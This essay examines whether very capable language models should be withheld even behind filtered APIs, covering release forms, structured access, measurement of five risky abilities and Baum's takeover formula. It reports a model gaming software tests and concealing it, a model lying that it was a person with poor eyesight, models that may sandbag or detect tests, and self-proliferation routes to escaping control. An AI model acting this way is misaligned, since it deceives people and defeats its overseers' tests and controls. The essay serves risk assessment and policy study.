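# When a general-purpose language model is too capable to release, and why a filtered API may not make it safe

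## What releasing a model means, and the claim that a filter may not be enough

A general-purpose language model can do many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, finding a fault in a program, summarising a contract and drafting a sales pitch. Policy documents usually call such models general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on their abilities and risks, contrasts them with systems that specialise in one function. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

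By itself a language model only produces text. Developers turn that text into action by building software, called scaffolding, around the model. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a store of notes. When the model's output contains a command for one of these tools, the software carries it out and returns the result as new text. The model then produces its next step, and the loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it. A model in such a loop is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents among the things an agent can do with little or no human oversight. Manus, a commercial agent, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. A model that can explain how to buy something may need only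 permission to use a purchasing tool before it can buy it.

Five abilities matter most in the debate about release: planning, writing code, finding information, influencing people, and using resources such as money or computing power. The claim is that once these abilities, taken together, pass some level, a developer should not offer the model to the public, even through an interface that filters inputs and outputs.

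### The forms of release

Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it, to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from a fully closed system to one whose weights, data and code anyone can download. Openness lets outsiders audit and study a system and keeps power from concentrating in a few large firms, but it also makes misuse harder to control. The argument about filters needs a slightly different division, because an API (an interface through which outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers) can be filtered or unfiltered, and open to everyone or only to approved customers. The table runs from the least control to the most.

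| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A file they can run, copy and retrain | Ask hosting sites to take copies down |
| Open API | Answers to whatever they send | Monitor use, limit volume, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Filtered API | Answers to requests that pass inspection | All of that, and block single requests, answers or actions |
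| Vetted access | Use of the model after a check of identity and purpose, often with fewer filters | Monitor and withdraw as above, and choose the users |
| Internal use only | No direct use of the model | Control all use, so long as nobody steals the weights |

A developer cannot take back published weights. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person will still find a copy. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the benefits of the same freedom. People can adapt a model to a minority language, run it without sending private data to a company, and look for flaws that the developer missed.

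Solaiman treats vetting as a separate choice that a developer can combine with either downloads or an API. Vetting works badly with downloads because an approved recipient can pass the file on. A temporary hold on weights can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

A filter on an API is any mechanism that inspects requests, answers or actions and blocks, alters or reroutes those it flags as harmful, often using a second model that classifies text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike refusal training, which changes them so that the model declines certain requests. Filters, refusal training, monitoring, account checks and bans together make up a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what those safeguards should block. Because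 the filter runs on the developer's computers, it does not cover copies of the weights run elsewhere. OpenAI (2024) told the US government, in a comment on open weights, that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove the safeguards.

### How the API became a safety measure

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in stages. The company published a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, the number of weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion,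 in November. Between stages it watched online forums and gave four universities and research centres access to study misuse, detection and bias.

Those monitoring public forums found no direct misuse, only discussion of it by people who showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this was weak evidence about the most capable attackers, because state-backed groups do not plan in public. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated the model, and one group published its version.

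Each stage of a staged release was also irreversible. Limiting a model's size hampers harmless uses as well as harmful ones, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything.

For GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, OpenAI chose an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons at the launch: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it launched, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI listed content filtering as one possible constraint, alongside human review, length limits and active monitoring. This early system relied heavily on people checking other people, which did not scale. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, and OpenAI was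 building automatic classifiers to screen them.

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, set out a theory of this practice in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model is both information and a tool. Someone who receives it as information can copy and alter it. Disclosing only part of that information will not enable only the good uses, because the recipient will know either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can then control who may do what with the model, and for which purpose, and can prevent users from removing those controls by restricting modification and copying.

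*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, credits the GPT-3 API with two strengths. The first, which he calls "risk disaggregation", is that a developer with an API can allow some uses of a model and forbid others, such as allowing grammar correction but not political propaganda. A developer that publishes weights has to make one decision for the whole model. The second is iteration, because the developer can see how people use the model and change the rules. This eases the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that societies tend to learn what a technology does only after it has spread too far to recall. In April 2021, for instance, it emerged that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add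 a filter. Some players then complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop".

Later experience supports part of this. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

The thesis also acknowledges that the API works as a control only while no comparable model is freely available. In early 2022, the cost of training still kept open copies of GPT-3 off the market. Misuse can also depend on circumstances that the developer cannot see. In 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, had a doctoral student run his prompts through GPT-3 and posted the results as self-help articles without saying where they came from. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Nothing in the text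 itself looked like abuse, and the experiment ended after about two weeks because Porr chose to stop. Structured access also faces the political objection that it centralises power in the companies that own the interfaces. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes up that idea and proposes that regulators, instead of developers, administer tiers of access.

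The harms in these cases were mostly small and repeated, such as spam, fake articles and abusive stories. Reversible access works well against them because a developer can learn from early incidents and prevent later ones. It works much less well against harm that is severe the first time it happens, because closing the account afterwards does not undo the damage.

### The argument in five premises

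The argument against releasing the most capable models, even behind a filter, has no known original source. The full argument follows.

1. Each of the five abilities can reach a level at which it would enable severe harm.
2. The abilities are more dangerous together than apart.
3. Developers or regulators can draw a line at some level of these abilities and test whether a model has crossed it.
4. Above that line, filters leave serious harm possible.
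5. The harm that remains outweighs the benefit of release.

Therefore a developer should not release a model above the line, even behind a filter.

This goes further than most earlier advice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises a study in which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models, but offered staged release and gated access as alternatives. Developers' own rules have also tended to make release depend on safeguards. Under the policy OpenAI described in 2024, the company would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless its safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". A developer with such a rule accepts something like premises 1 and 3 and judges premise 4 separately for each model.

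A single ability, such as coding, could make a model too dangerous by itself, so premise 2 is needed only when a model seems tolerable on each of the five abilities separately. In that case, premise 2 is in tension with premise 3, because the more the abilities amplify one another, the less separate tests reveal about their combined effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this difficulty in its discussion of AI systems escaping human control. It says that even with agreed thresholds, capabilities may interact in ways not yet well understood, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed one.

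Premise 4 can hold for two reasons. A filter may fail because someone finds a jailbreak, or it may work as designed and still allow harm, as any filter would have done with Porr's articles.

Premise 5 requires a comparison that includes what the public loses when a developer withholds a useful model and the marginal risk of releasing it, meaning how much the release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. If an equally able model is already free to download, withholding a second one prevents little. But a developer can abuse this reasoning, since a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The comparison may also depend on the form of release. A few hundred vetted security researchers present fewer chances of misuse than the general public, so someone could accept all five premises for a public API but reject the fifth for vetted access.

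### Misuse and autonomous action

In these premises, "harm" covers two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses the model to do something they could not otherwise do, or could do only more slowly. The other is autonomous action, in which the model does harm that nobody asked for while pursuing some goal with its tools. The two can overlap, since a person might instruct a model to escape human control.

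Misuse and autonomous action call for different evidence. For misuse, the main question is capability, meaning what the model can do when somebody tries hard to make it. The developer can assume that some users of a public model will have bad intentions. Autonomous action also requires propensity, meaning what the model tends to do unasked. A model could be able to copy itself to another computer and never do so. Propensity is difficult to test because some models can tell a test from ordinary use, so good conduct in a test may be a poor guide to how they behave outside it.

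The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a model's setting that also affect the danger of losing control of it: how critical the systems it works with are, what channels it has to the outside world, and which actions it is allowed to take. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to escape control than an agent that can rent computing power.

Filters and non-release therefore protect differently against misuse and autonomous action. To prevent misuse, a filter screens what passes between the user and the model, while withholding the model keeps outsiders from using it at all unless they steal it. To prevent harmful autonomous action, a filter has to inspect what the model does with its tools, since the user's request may be innocent. Withholding the model helps less with this danger, because a company may still give the model code to write, computers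 to run and access to its own network, and outsiders will know little about how it behaves there.

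## The five abilities and how each is measured

Premise 1 is that each of the five abilities can reach a level that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the scale of such harm with tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or upheaval comparable to a war between states. Researchers can't run a test that does such damage, so they measure how well models do on tasks that resemble parts of a harmful project, and then have to judge how well the same skill would work outside the test.

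People easily get that judgment wrong, because each ability resembles something else a model can do. For example, they can mistake completing a long task for planning, or reciting a fact for finding one.

### Planning

Planning here means choosing a series of steps that depend on one another to reach a distant goal, and changing them when obstacles or opponents get in the way. Shevlane et al. add that the skill should carry over to unfamiliar situations and should not rely heavily on trial and error. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard, which he calls strategizing. The system must also know its own abilities and those of the people and machines around it, and achieve its goals against intelligent opposition.

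The figures that people most often cite as evidence of planning come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. They measure the length of task a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful human times becomes the length of the task. An agent built on the model then attempts each task six times, and human reviewers look through the runs that may have involved cheating. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

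P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 0.8, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/b).

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures make b in the formula about 0.6, a shallow slope, which means the model's success rate fell only from about 80% on half-hour tasks to about 50% on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

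Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for five hours. The model's chance of success can also differ between tasks of similar length, so it does not necessarily have an even chance on every five-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

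*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values up to Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
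| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The newest values are also the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements beyond that length are unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more certain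 than any single horizon, which is a problem for a release rule because it has to use a specific horizon.

METR's long tasks test part of what planning requires. The typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. But the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and the faults in a program do not adapt to the person repairing it. A model can therefore do very well on these tasks without having to guess what an opponent will do next.

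Models also do less well when the work is less tidy. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as evidence on AI's role in AI research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays some of the results. Progress on some abilities continued to be exponential, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities.

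The two largest sets of figures from inside AI companies show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A METR-style estimate would be 33 times the OpenAI figure.

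Part of that gap exists because the two estimates measure time differently. METR uses the time a newcomer to the project would need, and the essay accepts that an expert who already knew the code might be up to ten times faster. The long estimate is also extrapolated from an index of general capability, because METR did not measure those models directly. Even so, much of the 33-fold gap remains, and untidy work is the most likely explanation.

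This is less reassuring about misuse than about employment, because an attacker doesn't need what a company needs, an agent that succeeds nearly every time at whatever comes up. An attacker can choose well-defined tasks with a clear result, run each many times, and benefit even if only one attempt in ten succeeds.

Baum describes a game, from a study by O'Gara, that is a hard case for any definition of planning. One player secretly kills the others while they try to work out who is responsible. Language models could succeed at it, and the more advanced models did better. Unlike METR's tasks, the game has opponents, but it takes place in a small, controlled setting. It also rewards lying as much as foresight, so a win might show planning or only verbal skill.

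Premise 1 holds for planning only with a condition attached. A plan harms nobody until a person or a tool carries it out.

### Coding

Coding means writing and changing programs so they do what someone wants. Progress has been fast partly because a computer can often check the result. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check and works best when the check is quick and clear.

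Performance varies even within programming. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when assessors judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, since a program can pass its tests and still not be good enough for a colleague to accept.

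Coding is only one part of the ability to attack computer systems. Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that can find weaknesses in a system, write a program to exploit them, make good decisions once it is inside a network and avoid detection throughout. A strong programmer may be poor at the last two. In 2024 Baum observed that language models were already useful tools for human hackers and defenders, but were still some way from carrying out an operation alone.

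METR's tasks mix ordinary programming with computer security, so a time horizon does not separate the two abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests attack more directly, with a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The simplest score is the completion rate, the share of attempts that reach the end.

The completion rate on a long chain can mislead because a small gain in reliability at each step can raise it a lot. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, regardless of what happened before. At 95% per step, it would finish about 19% of attempts. At 98%, it would finish about 52%. Real steps are not independent, and a model that fails at one may find a way around it. The completion rate also doesn't measure how well the model would do against security staff who were looking for it.

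The hardest cases to classify involve finding flaws. If a model finds a mistake in a company's server software that would let a stranger in, the company's engineers need that finding to repair the software, and an intruder needs it to break in. Baum lists uses on both sides, including repairing bugs in hardware designs and testing systems for weak points. A test that scores only the discovery gives the same score for either use, so a rule that withholds high-scoring models also keeps them from defenders.

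Premise 1 is easier to defend for coding than for the other four abilities. Hospitals, payment systems and power grids run on software, and once someone has written an attack program, copying it takes almost no effort.

### Finding information

Finding information means discovering something the model did not learn in training and judging whether it is right, while reciting means producing something it did learn. Developers often cannot tell from the answer alone which the model has done.

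The distinction between stored knowledge and search affects how to read other tests. METR says its agents are fast partly because they need to look up less than people do. In those cases the model uses knowledge stored in its weights where a person would search. But that knowledge stops at the end of training, and it does not include a particular company's files. A model that can search those files is useful, or dangerous, in a way that a knowledgeable model without tools is not.

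A common web-research test gives a model a browser and a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. If the answer was in the training data, the test may measure memory instead of research ability. METR's horizon barely measures this ability. METR does not count searching ten million words for one fact as a long task, because many copies of a model could divide the text between them. But being able to divide the search this way is an advantage to someone who badly wants that fact.

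Models are better at finding information than at judging it. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Baum gives the older example of Galactica, a model that Meta built for scientific work and took offline after three days because it tended to invent results. A researcher who gathers a lot but cannot tell good sources from bad may end up worse informed than one who gathers little.

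Shevlane's group uses the term situational awareness for a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and for its knowledge of which company built it, where its servers are and who controls them. Situational awareness matters a great deal in deciding how far to trust a test, though most of it has no bearing on whether a model can answer a customer's questions.

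The Decoder describes a case involving GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that is hard to assign to a single ability. During METR's software tests, the model used faults in the testing setup to get answers it was not supposed to see, then tried to hide what it had done. As a result, METR has no time horizon for the model that it considers reliable. The model cheated at programming, but it was fairly good at gathering information, since it worked out where an answer might be and got it, and the methods it used belong under computer attack.

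Shevlane and colleagues left browsing the internet off their list of dangerous capabilities because it is useful for many purposes, though they granted that it might matter. Premise 1 is weaker for browsing than for coding. Searching can be the decisive step towards severe harm when dangerous knowledge is scattered, as in the work Baum cites on models that supplied information about making chemical weapons. But if an ordinary search engine would find the same pages, a model adds little besides speed.

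### Influencing people

Honest persuasion gives people reasons that they can check and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgment, for instance by lying, concealing who is speaking or playing on their fears. Baum uses "social manipulation" more broadly, for any way of getting people or institutions to help a system, knowingly or not, including trade and coercion. In his best-known example, a language model was reportedly trying to get a worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.

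Most of the careful measurement covers persuasion in general and doesn't separate honest persuasion from dishonest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

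| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the two experiments with the public and the debaters, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average, so the models' advantage did not depend on a few weak opponents. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

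Hackenburg's team then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Coaching produced the best human result in the study, 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words with almost no delay. Under the limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

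Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what it said was wrong. This makes it less reassuring that the study measured "persuasion" instead of "manipulation". The experiment did not test whether models would deceive people on purpose, but it suggests that a model instructed to do so would be almost as persuasive.

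In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and in the first experiment they gave a stranger a median of about 14 minutes of attention, much more than most political messages get.

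For an election campaign, then, reach probably matters more than skill, because a shift of two points matters little unless the model can reach millions of people. A fraudster, by contrast, needs the effect to last only until the victim has sent the money. Premise 1 is plausible for this ability mainly because a service that can hold one persuasive conversation can hold a million at once, which no team of canvassers could do.

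Anyone who wanted to ban manipulative fundraising would find it hard to tell whether the charity experiment counted. The model was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which sounds like honest persuasion. Yet participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on emotional pressure and on drawing them into larger commitments step by step. Those ratings reflect participants' impressions rather than the techniques the model used, and people who feel convinced may give high ratings on everything.

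### Using resources

Using resources means turning money, computing power or other people's work into results. Acquiring resources means getting more of them, whether by earning, borrowing or stealing. A model can be good at one and bad at the other.

METR measures the first ability by the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the sum of money at which a person and an agent achieve equal improvement. An agent usually does better with a smaller budget and a person with a larger one.

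For its first trial, METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models the March 2026 record as a starting point and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

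The trial covered a single project, and it was hard because the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. The human figures are based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of their effort. If people actually needed more than $2,500 for each percent of improvement, the agents would compare better. As it stands, the result suggests that these models were good value for small sums but poor value for large ones.

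Companies nevertheless give models large budgets. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. People decide how much these agents get, so the agents are using resources rather than acquiring them.

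Self-replication tests, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, are designed to measure acquisition. They target an ability close to what Shevlane's group calls self-proliferation. A model with this ability could break out of the computer it runs on, copy its own weights, earn money through online work or ransom demands, rent computing power with the proceeds and run many other AI systems on it. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. An agent that can rent a server on its owner's account may fail the identity check needed to open its own.

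Using resources is hard to distinguish from acquiring them when the task is to make money. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to run an online shop at a profit. If the agent spends its revenue on more stock, it is doing what the owner asked. If it buys a second server to handle more orders, it is arguably still doing what the owner asked, but it now controls more computing power than anyone gave it. The second server would count as a success in a test of commercial skill but might count as a warning in a test of self-replication.

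Judging by the expenditure horizon, resource use is the ability furthest from enabling severe harm by itself, because the models in that trial beat people only when little money was at stake. They could still lower the cost of cheap, repetitive schemes, which people with few resources can afford to run.

### How the list compares with earlier ones

Lists of dangerous abilities predate the language models they are now used to judge. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that might let one AI system quickly take over the world. Baum based his characteristics C1 to C6 on them and compared each with the language models of 2024. He added a seventh, dangerous goals, so that a simple risk formula could separate a system's ability to take over from the likelihood of catastrophe if it had that ability. Shevlane and colleagues, writing for people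 who test models, listed nine capabilities and were as concerned with human misuse as with systems acting on their own.

| Ability | Baum, after Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategizing | Long-horizon planning, political strategy |
| Coding | Hacking | Cyber-offense |
| Finding information | No separate entry | Situational awareness |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy |
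| Using resources | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation |
| Missing from the five | Intelligence amplification, technology research | AI development, weapons acquisition, the rest of self-proliferation |

The list of five is broader than the earlier lists in two ways. It includes coding where they include attack, and it counts finding information as a separate ability. Nearly every customer wants these added skills, so a limit on the five abilities would catch harmless models more often than a limit on the earlier lists. It would also give earlier warning, because a model has to be able to program before it can write an attack.

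Baum warned that his characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and some of his verdicts are already out of date. He judged planning to be the most important characteristic and language models' most obvious weakness, citing GPT-4's failure to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to at least 16 hours, although they do not measure the planning against opponents that he had in mind. He thought the models showed substantial promise only in social manipulation and economic productivity. The persuasion experiments support his view of social manipulation, but the speedrun offers much less support for his view of economic productivity.

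The five abilities leave out intelligence amplification, a system's ability to increase its own intelligence, and this omission may matter more than what they add. Bostrom and Baum both list it, and its nearest counterpart in Shevlane's list is AI development. In 2024 Baum wrote that he would worry much more if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models. They are not yet doing most of it, but their share has grown. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though sceptical of fast forecasts, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR's judgment that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. A release rule based on the five abilities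 would measure skill at AI research only indirectly, through scores for coding and planning. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% across different parts of the same research work, which suggests that such scores would be a rough guide at best.

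## Why the abilities are more dangerous together

Premise 2 is that the five abilities are more dangerous together than apart. The case against release depends on a strong sense of this premise, in which each ability makes the others more useful, so the danger of all five is greater than the sum of their separate dangers. Economists call such things complements. If each ability only gave a model one more way to do harm, the premise would be true in a weaker sense.

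### How one ability helps another

A model that can find information about people can tailor its attempts to influence them. A message that mentions the recipient's manager and this week's project is harder to dismiss than one that goes to a million strangers. The model can use such messages to obtain a password or a payment. With a password, a model that can also write code may take control of a company's computers, and the files on them contain more information about the people who work there. With money, it can buy computing power to run more copies of itself. A model that can plan can put these steps in an order that works and change the order when a step fails.

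Baum describes several of the same links. Manipulating people can help with hacking, research and business, and profits can fund any of the other activities. Hacking can provide information for manipulating people, or computing power that a system can use to increase its own intelligence. Some of these links run in both directions, so improving one ability can improve another, which can then further improve the first.

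Abilities can also replace one another. A model that finds a working password on a public web page does not need to trick anyone into revealing one. Suppose searching works 30% of the time and tricking someone works 30% of the time, independently. A model that can do both gets in 51% of the time, which is more than 30% but less than the sum of 60%. Here premise 2 holds only in the weak sense. The strong sense depends on projects that need several abilities in the same attempt.

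### A project with 20 steps

Suppose a harmful project has 20 steps, four for each ability, and every step has to succeed. A model has a 99% chance of success at each step that uses four of the abilities, but only a 50% chance at each step that uses the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

0.99^16 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. If the fifth ability improves to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99^20, or about 82%.

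A weaker model would still almost always fail after the same improvement. With all five abilities at 50%, the project would succeed about once in a million attempts, and raising one ability to 99% would increase that to about 15 in a million. The improvement multiplies both models' chance of success by about 15, but only the model that was already good at everything else becomes dangerous. A test of the fifth ability alone would show the same rise in both models, from 50% to 99%.

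Average success rates can also be misleading. The model with one weak ability has an average success rate of 89% per step, but a model that scored 89% on all five abilities would complete the project about 10% of the time, twice as often as the model with the weak ability.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, which is often untrue in real projects. A model that fails to persuade one cautious person may fail with every cautious person. If the four weak steps succeed or fail together, their chance of success counts once instead of four times, and the project succeeds about 43% of the time. Dependence can also hurt the attacker, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear routes to harm from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact or feed back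 on each other. The 20 steps form a linear route. The paper also classifies the misuse of models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear, so the example suits that kind of project better than one in which many systems affect each other.

An attacker can often retry a failed step. With three tries at each weak step, the project succeeds about half the time, and seven tries raise a 50% chance of success at a step to about 99%. Retrying helps only if the model notices the failure and the failure does no damage. A program that crashes does little harm, but a person who has seen through one false message will be suspicious of the next. Retrying also doesn't help with a step that the model always fails, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

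Finally, a person or other software can supply an ability the model lacks. A persuasive fraudster who can't program, for example, could use a model that programs well but isn't persuasive. Baum cites a system that combined a language model with separate planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. He thought such combinations might be a more likely route to takeover than a language model alone.

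The table gives the chance of success under each assumption.

| Assumption | Fifth ability at 50% | Fifth ability at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 5% | 82% |
| The four weak steps succeed or fail together | 43% | 84% |
| Three tries at each of the four weak steps | 50% | 85% |
| Twenty independent attempts at the whole project, one success needed | 66% | Nearly 100% |
| A skilled person does the four weak steps | 82% | 82% |

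The difference between the two columns shows how much protection a missing ability gives. It is large when a model works alone and has one chance, and it disappears when a skilled person supplies that ability.

### Baum's formula for takeover

Baum put the relation between abilities and danger into a formula for an extreme case, in which AI systems take control of the world and cause a catastrophe:

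R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of that catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the systems can take over, and it depends on C1 to C6, the six characteristics he adapted from Bostrom. P_K is the probability that a takeover catastrophe happens if the systems can cause one, and it depends on C7, whether they pursue dangerous goals.

Baum did not put numbers into the formula or specify the form of P_T, saying only that it is complex because the six characteristics depend on each other. The 20-step product is one simple form it could take. Because the formula multiplies its two terms, the risk is close to zero when either term is. But when a person misuses a model, the second term gives much less protection because the person supplies the dangerous goal.

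In 2024 Baum found large gaps between what language models could do and what a takeover might require, and he judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low. He did not set it at zero because models might have undiscovered abilities, a takeover might require less than theorized, and models might be hiding what they could do.

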